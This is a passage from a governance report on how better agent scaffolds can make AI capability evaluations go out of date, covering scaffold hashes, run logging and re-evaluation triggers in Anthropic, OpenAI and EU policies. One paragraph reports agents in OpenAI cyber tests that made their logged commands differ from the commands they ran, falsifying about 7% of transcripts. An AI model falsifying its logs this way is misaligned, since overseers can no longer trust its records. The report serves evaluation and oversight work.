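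| Loopline and ReAct scores | Someone gets 45 with a scaffold public since June | The testers never reported trying it |
| 60 practice tasks | Loopline overtakes Fieldkit on software repair | This may not matter, because the company chose on hacking tasks |
| Five programmers, $50,000, three months | A $200,000 private scaffold becomes free | The assumed attackers can now use it |
| Eight fixable failures | Fieldkit's developers repair the lost notes | The score could rise to about 42 without any new idea |
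| Notes kept through context resets | Another scaffold adds this feature | The company's own reason for doubt has arrived |

In this example, Fieldkit beat Loopline by only five of 60 practice tasks. That is weak evidence that Fieldkit is better, since the gap could easily be luck. A reader who saw only "best available scaffold" would not know how close the comparison was.

### Secret scaffolds

A company that keeps its scaffold secret can still publish a hash of it, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. With a strong formula such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the company saves a copy of the scaffold, an auditor can later recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one.

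The company should publish the full hash. A seven-character commit label is enough to find public code, but it has only about 268 million possible values, so a computer could quickly produce a different scaffold with the same label. Separate hashes for the code, prompts and tools let readers see which part has changed. For a short prompt or tool list, the company should add a long random string before calculating the hash and keep that string secret too, because outsiders could otherwise guess likely contents until one matched.

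A hash published before the test shows that the company had settled on those files before it knew the score, while one first published in the system card shows only that the files haven't changed since then. Neither proves that the company used the files in the test or that the scaffold was good, so someone has to inspect the files and the run records. Gertler and colleagues therefore insist that companies keep the material each hash was computed from.

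This kind of access is becoming more common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its conclusions.

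Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims. Apollo is concerned with the risk that models secretly work against their developers, but the method would also suit claims about scaffolds. An auditor could check whether Fieldkit solved 23 practice tasks, and whether the company had tried a stronger scaffold and left it out, but would struggle to check a claim as vague as "state-of-the-art elicitation". The auditor's statement should have its own date, since a scaffold that was impressive in September may be ordinary by spring.

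### Agents and tools that change by themselves

Commercial coding agents can update between runs. Testers can switch off automatic updates, keep a copy of the installed program and record its version. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording the full configuration at the start and end of each run, plus any important change during it. The recommendation also covers agents that edit their own tools or instructions while they work.

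The agent shouldn't be able to alter these records. Gertler and colleagues describe an investigation of OpenAI's internal cyber tests in July 2026, in which agents had shared ways to make the logged commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified material, all of it small in scale. An auditor relying on such logs could be wrong about what the scaffold did.

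Even a frozen program may depend on prompts or settings that its supplier can change on a remote server. A tester can check for this by running a few control tasks at the start and end of testing. If the agent solves 12 of 20 tasks at the start and 4 at the end, something has probably changed, though the tester may not know what. This check would miss small changes because scores also vary by chance.

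Testers can't freeze a supplier's web search service, but they can name it, give the dates they used it and save everything it returned. *Agentic World Modeling* calls for logs complete enough to replay a run, but a replay works only while the agent makes the same searches. A better scaffold will probably make different searches, and the saved results won't contain the answers. A second score from a fixed offline collection of pages therefore helps with re-tests. It may be lower than the live score, but the conditions will stay the same. Gertler and colleagues also want testers to declare any part they couldn't observe, so that nobody takes a gap in the record to mean that the part didn't change.

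### Scaffolds too dangerous to release

When even describing the scaffold could help attackers, STREAM lets a company leave out the sensitive details, provided it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The company can still publish the dates, the budget, the scores and a hash.

If a company keeps its scaffold secret, outsiders can't repeat the test, so the company should also run a public scaffold on the same tasks with the same budget. Suppose the secret scaffold solves 34 tasks and the public one solves 27. If a new public scaffold later solves 33, readers will know that attackers can now get nearly the same performance from software anyone can download. With only the secret scaffold's score, they could learn this only if they had the tasks and a comparable version of the model. If the tasks are secret too,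 an auditor would have to run the new scaffold.

If the scaffold leaked, the company's stated assumption about who has access would no longer hold, even though the code, hash and score were unchanged. The company would then need to correct that line of its statement and date the correction, which it could do without revealing more about how the scaffold works.

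## When a better scaffold should reopen an evaluation

A dated statement lets readers see that a test result has gone out of date, but it doesn't oblige the company to test again. For that, the company needs a re-evaluation trigger, a condition stated in advance under which it must repeat the test. Companies have tied re-testing to the calendar, to their own monitoring of new techniques, and to events such as the release of a stronger model. None of the policies below ties re-testing to how many points someone else's scaffold adds.

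### Anthropic's move from three months to six

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. The testers had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, and Anthropic thought this led to better results. Version 2 of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

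A three-day delay is weak evidence for extending the interval by three months, and the longer interval doubles the time a much better scaffold can go untested. Good elicitation takes time. Turtayev and colleagues spent five weeks on InterCode-CTF, which is more than a third of a quarter. But Anthropic could have kept a quick check every quarter and done the careful work twice a year.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met that standard if effective compute had grown fourfold on relevant tests, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. In a footnote, Anthropic listed agent scaffolding among those methods. The six-month rule covered existing models as well as new ones, so a model could need a full assessment even though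 its weights hadn't changed. Anthropic aimed to finish such an assessment within about a month, and its Responsible Scaling Officer could order one early.

Because the rule was based on elapsed time, it treated six months in which little changed the same as six months in which a new scaffold doubled everyone's scores. Its advantage was that it applied even if nobody at the company had noticed the new scaffold.

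Anthropic dropped the rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that are public on a "coverage date", which can be no more than 30 days before publication. Older models are therefore discussed at least twice a year. But the policy doesn't require testers to run new evaluations for each report or to look for better scaffolds since the last one, so Anthropic could meet the deadline with a year-old score.

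Anthropic also promises an analysis between reports when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or when it internally uses a model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For a newly released model, the comparison in version 3.1 was with the models in the latest Risk Report. In version 3.4, it is with every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. Under either version, a new scaffold for an old model wouldn't require an extra analysis.

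### OpenAI's promise to keep watch

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to monitor changes in elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed". A company that does this well can respond within days instead of waiting for a scheduled review. But OpenAI doesn't say who does the monitoring, how often, or how large a change has to be to trigger a reassessment. "Reassess our evaluations" could also mean testing released models again, or only improving the tests for the next model.

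The framework's rules on scope fit the narrower reading better because they apply to new or updated deployments. They cover a new agent if it substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. They also cover a significant change to an existing model's deployment, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change means the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. A scaffold that OpenAI builds and deploys can therefore reopen the evaluation. If another company builds the same scaffold, OpenAI's deployment hasn't changed, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases and could choose to include this one.

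Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, the company decides every six months whether to update its report to the regulator for its most capable models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it updates a model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. The second condition is broad enough to cover a scaffold built outside OpenAI. But OpenAI's examples of reasons to update a report are further training, riskier uses within its own systems and serious incidents, none of which involves progress by outsiders.

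The omission may not mean much, because the document is a public summary and the full version may contain more. The Preparedness Framework's commitment to monitor new techniques is also still in effect.

### The EU Code's clause on better methods

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to making a better scaffold a reason to reopen an evaluation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that signs the Code to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include a development that materially improves "the state of the art of model evaluation methods". Since the Code counts scaffolding as part of elicitation, a much better scaffold would probably count as such a development, whoever built it.

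The same grounds require the company to do a full risk assessment, not just edit the document, though it can reuse any earlier work that still holds. If the company itself is changing the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it becomes aware of the problem.

The Code also requires each company to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would fail. If one of them occurs, that is grounds for an update. A company could write a precise trigger, such as "a public scaffold that adds 9 points", or a vague one, such as "major advances in elicitation", which would be much harder to enforce.

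The Code's six-month rule is stricter than OpenAI's summary of it. The European Commission expects an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI promises to decide whether an update is needed. One exemption covers models whose capabilities and "affordances", which include access to tools and computing power, haven't changed. A company could argue that nothing has changed because the weights are the same, and a regulator could reply that users can now connect the model to much better tools. OpenAI's version of the exemption is looser, requiring only that capabilities haven't "materially" changed.

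The Code also requires lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, but these don't have to meet its standard for state-of-the-art elicitation. A quick automated test that uses last year's scaffold can't measure how much a newer one improves the model's performance.

The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by recalling models, until August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have therefore had little time to learn how large an improvement must be to count as "material".

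| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Does an outside scaffold count? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first policy | Three months, or fourfold growth in effective compute | Only because the date arrives | Every three months |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Six months of new methods, or fourfold growth in effective compute | Yes, but measured in months | About a month |
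| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Regular Risk Reports; more capable or riskier models | Not named | Three to six months; 30 days for riskier internal models |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | New or changed deployments; monitoring | Unclear | "As needed" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Material change in risk | Possibly, but not among the examples | A decision every six months |
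| European Commission, EU Code | Safety case materially undermined | Probably, as a better evaluation method | "Reasonable" time; six-monthly reports |

### A trigger based on the safety margin

A company could replace "material" with a number from its own test. Suppose a model solves 41 of 100 hacking tasks with the best scaffold its testers found. The company's warning level is 60%, the score at which it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval is about ±10 points, so the model's true success rate could be as high as 51%. That leaves a safety margin of about 9 points. If the testers suspected under-elicitation, they would also subtract an allowance for it from that margin.

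Four months later, a research group publishes a scaffold that adds 12 points on a similar model. Because 12 is more than 9, the company has to run the scaffold on its own model. It can no longer assume that its model isn't dangerous, although the result from the similar model doesn't prove any danger.

A company can reopen an evaluation in response to a better scaffold only if someone notices the scaffold. The company should make a named person responsible for checking leaderboards, papers, software repositories and competitors' products every month. That person also needs to hear from the company's own product teams, who may have built a better scaffold than any public one.

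The company also has to define what counts as a new scaffold, or it will spend its time testing trivial updates. A sensible definition would cover any scaffold that the assumed attackers have become able to use since the elicitation date, including an expensive private one that has become free. The company should compare the new scaffold's performance with that of the scaffold in the original test, using the same budget. If it compared each release only with the previous one, three releases that each added 4 points would never set off the trigger, even though they add 12 points in total.

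The re-run can be small. The company tests the same model snapshot, in a version that rarely refuses, on the same 100 tasks with the new scaffold. It also repeats some tasks with the old scaffold to check that nothing else has changed. If the new scaffold solves 45 tasks, the upper end of the interval is about 55%. The company can then stop there, but its margin has shrunk to about 5 points, so a smaller improvement will trigger another re-run. If the new scaffold solves 50 or more, the interval reaches the warning level and the company has to do a full evaluation, with more attempts, several tuned scaffolds and expert testers.

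Running only 50 of the tasks would cost half as much, but the interval would widen to about ±14 points, so a score as low as 46% would require a full evaluation. If the new scaffold were no better than the old one, and each re-run used a fresh sample of tasks, the 50-task version would lead to an unnecessary full evaluation about 28% of the time, compared with 4% for the 100-task version. If the new scaffold had raised the true success rate to 60%, either version would miss this only about 2% of the time. The 50-task version is therefore about as safe, but the extra full evaluations may make it more expensive overall.

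The company also needs deadlines, such as two weeks for the re-run and four more for the full evaluation. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so four weeks is about the minimum. If the company misses a deadline, it should treat the model as having reached the threshold. Otherwise, it could avoid an unwelcome result by testing slowly.

In the meantime, the company can limit the danger without withdrawing the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed interim measures for a model whose required safeguards weren't ready, which would also suit this situation. Anthropic could block some responses, switch to a weaker model for a particular subject, or make its monitoring more sensitive. If the full evaluation confirms the problem, the company has to add permanent safeguards or restrict access. Under the Code, it may have to withdraw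 or recall the model.

This kind of trigger needs a test with a meaningful score, so it wouldn't have worked for Anthropic's staff survey on automated research.

### Cost, false alarms and the incentive not to look

If ten notable new scaffolds came out each year and each one reopened every test, a company with six models would face 60 re-runs a year. A margin-based trigger avoids most of them. A model that solved 10 of the 100 tasks would have about 44 points of margin, so a scaffold that added 12 wouldn't require a re-run. Most re-runs would involve models close to the warning level, where a mistake would matter most. A company that finds the re-runs too expensive can build more margin into its original decision.

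False alarms are harder to avoid because the same scaffold can help one model and hold back another, as Claude Code did with two versions of Claude Opus on CORE-Bench. A gain on a similar model is a good reason to re-run the evaluation, but not to impose permanent safeguards. The trigger can also miss a dangerous gain, because a scaffold that adds 3 points to the similar model might add 15 to the company's own. The company should therefore also test its model with the best new scaffolds every six months, even if none has set off the trigger.

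A more serious problem is that a company may prefer not to know what its models can do with a better scaffold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, which studies AI governance, write that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Doing so could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive would discourage a company from searching hard for scaffolds that might push its models over the threshold.

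Some of the Code's wording makes this worse. A company has to act when it has "reasonable grounds", and its deadline is counted from when it becomes aware of them, so it may have less to do if it doesn't look as hard. But the European Commission also requires companies to monitor their models after release, and suggests checking public leaderboards and software repositories. In most cases, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the results by more than 30 business days.

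This access would solve much of the problem, because outsiders could run a new scaffold on the actual model. A company could also let a credible outside report start its deadline, even if its own staff had not noticed the scaffold. The company would still need to give the evaluators its tasks, or agree on a substitute, before anyone could compare the new score with the warning level.

### Retired models

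Under the Code, a company's duty to monitor a model ends when it takes the model off the market. Anthropic similarly limits its Risk Reports to models in public use and certain internal ones. These limits are reasonable if the company has securely deleted the weights, because no one can then run the model with a better scaffold.

But many retired models remain in storage, where someone could steal them. The Code requires companies to protect unreleased weights until they delete or publish them, but how much protection a model needs depends on what it can do. If the last test is two years old, the company may be guarding the model as though it were much less dangerous than it now is. The company should either delete the weights or keep the model on its list for re-testing.

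A retired model can also affect decisions about newer ones. Under the Code, a company can skip some work on a new model by showing that it is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" the company has already assessed. If a better scaffold shows that the old model was more dangerous than the company thought, the comparison may no longer hold. The company then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. One re-test could reopen the assessments of several models, which is a good reason to re-test the reference model first.

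### Released weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, so a later test can reveal a mistake but can't help fix it. OpenAI treats the release of an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. Safeguards offer little help after such a release. Anthropic warned in version 2.2 of its policy that a model with public weights might be unable to pass its tests of resistance to misuse, because people can easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The case for releasing the weights therefore depends mostly on the model lacking the dangerous ability, even with any scaffold that appears while people are still using it.

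Publishing a model's weights requires a much larger margin than hosting the model and re-testing it regularly. Suppose scaffolds add 8 points a year, METR's central estimate for GPT-4, and the warning level is again 60% on 100 tasks. A company that re-tests a hosted model every six months needs an allowance of 4 points, so it could accept a score of up to about 46%. If it published the weights and expected people to use them for four years, it would need an allowance of 32 points and could accept only about 20%. These figures assume steady gains, and a single large jump could use up either allowance early.

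One objection is that four years is too long, because attackers will have moved on to better models by then. If a stronger open model with the same dangerous ability appears after two years, the older one adds little danger. The company would then need an allowance of only 16 points and could accept a score of about 34%. But the company would be relying on other developers to release a dangerous model. If they were more careful than it expected, its own model would remain the best one available to attackers.

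Delaying the release of the weights is safer. The European Commission lists initially withholding them as an example safety measure. A company could offer the model on its own servers for a year, test it with each strong new scaffold, and publish the weights only if enough margin remained. It would still have to forecast the following years, but it could use a year of measurements from its own model instead of METR's 2024 estimate.

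Retesting is still useful after the weights are public. If a new scaffold takes the model past the warning level, the company can warn governments and the likely targets of an attack. It can also hold back the weights of its next model, which would probably gain from the same scaffold.

### Assuming the threshold has been crossed

A company can avoid much of this work by applying the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needs them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this whenever the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic expected that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even while its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. OpenAI did much the same with Astra when it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

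Anthropic partly followed this approach for automated research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, but said this was becoming harder and more subjective to establish with confidence. Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without first having to settle exactly where the model stood relative to the threshold.

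This approach suits cases where the model's margin is small and the safeguards already exist. If a company has working filters for biological weapons, applying them to one more model may cost less than several rounds of re-testing. The approach also removes the incentive to avoid better scaffolds, because a higher score wouldn't add restrictions at that level.

Restricting a model without a proper test can be unfair to legitimate users. A security researcher might lose access to a useful model that would have passed. The safeguards also need their own tests, because people keep finding new ways around them. Anthropic required its executives to re-approve them at least once a year.

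A company that assumes its model has crossed one threshold still has to show that it hasn't reached the next, as Anthropic's policy required. Assuming that the model has crossed the next one too can bring much heavier restrictions. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Few companies would accept a halt just because a new scaffold had appeared, so they would have to run the test again.
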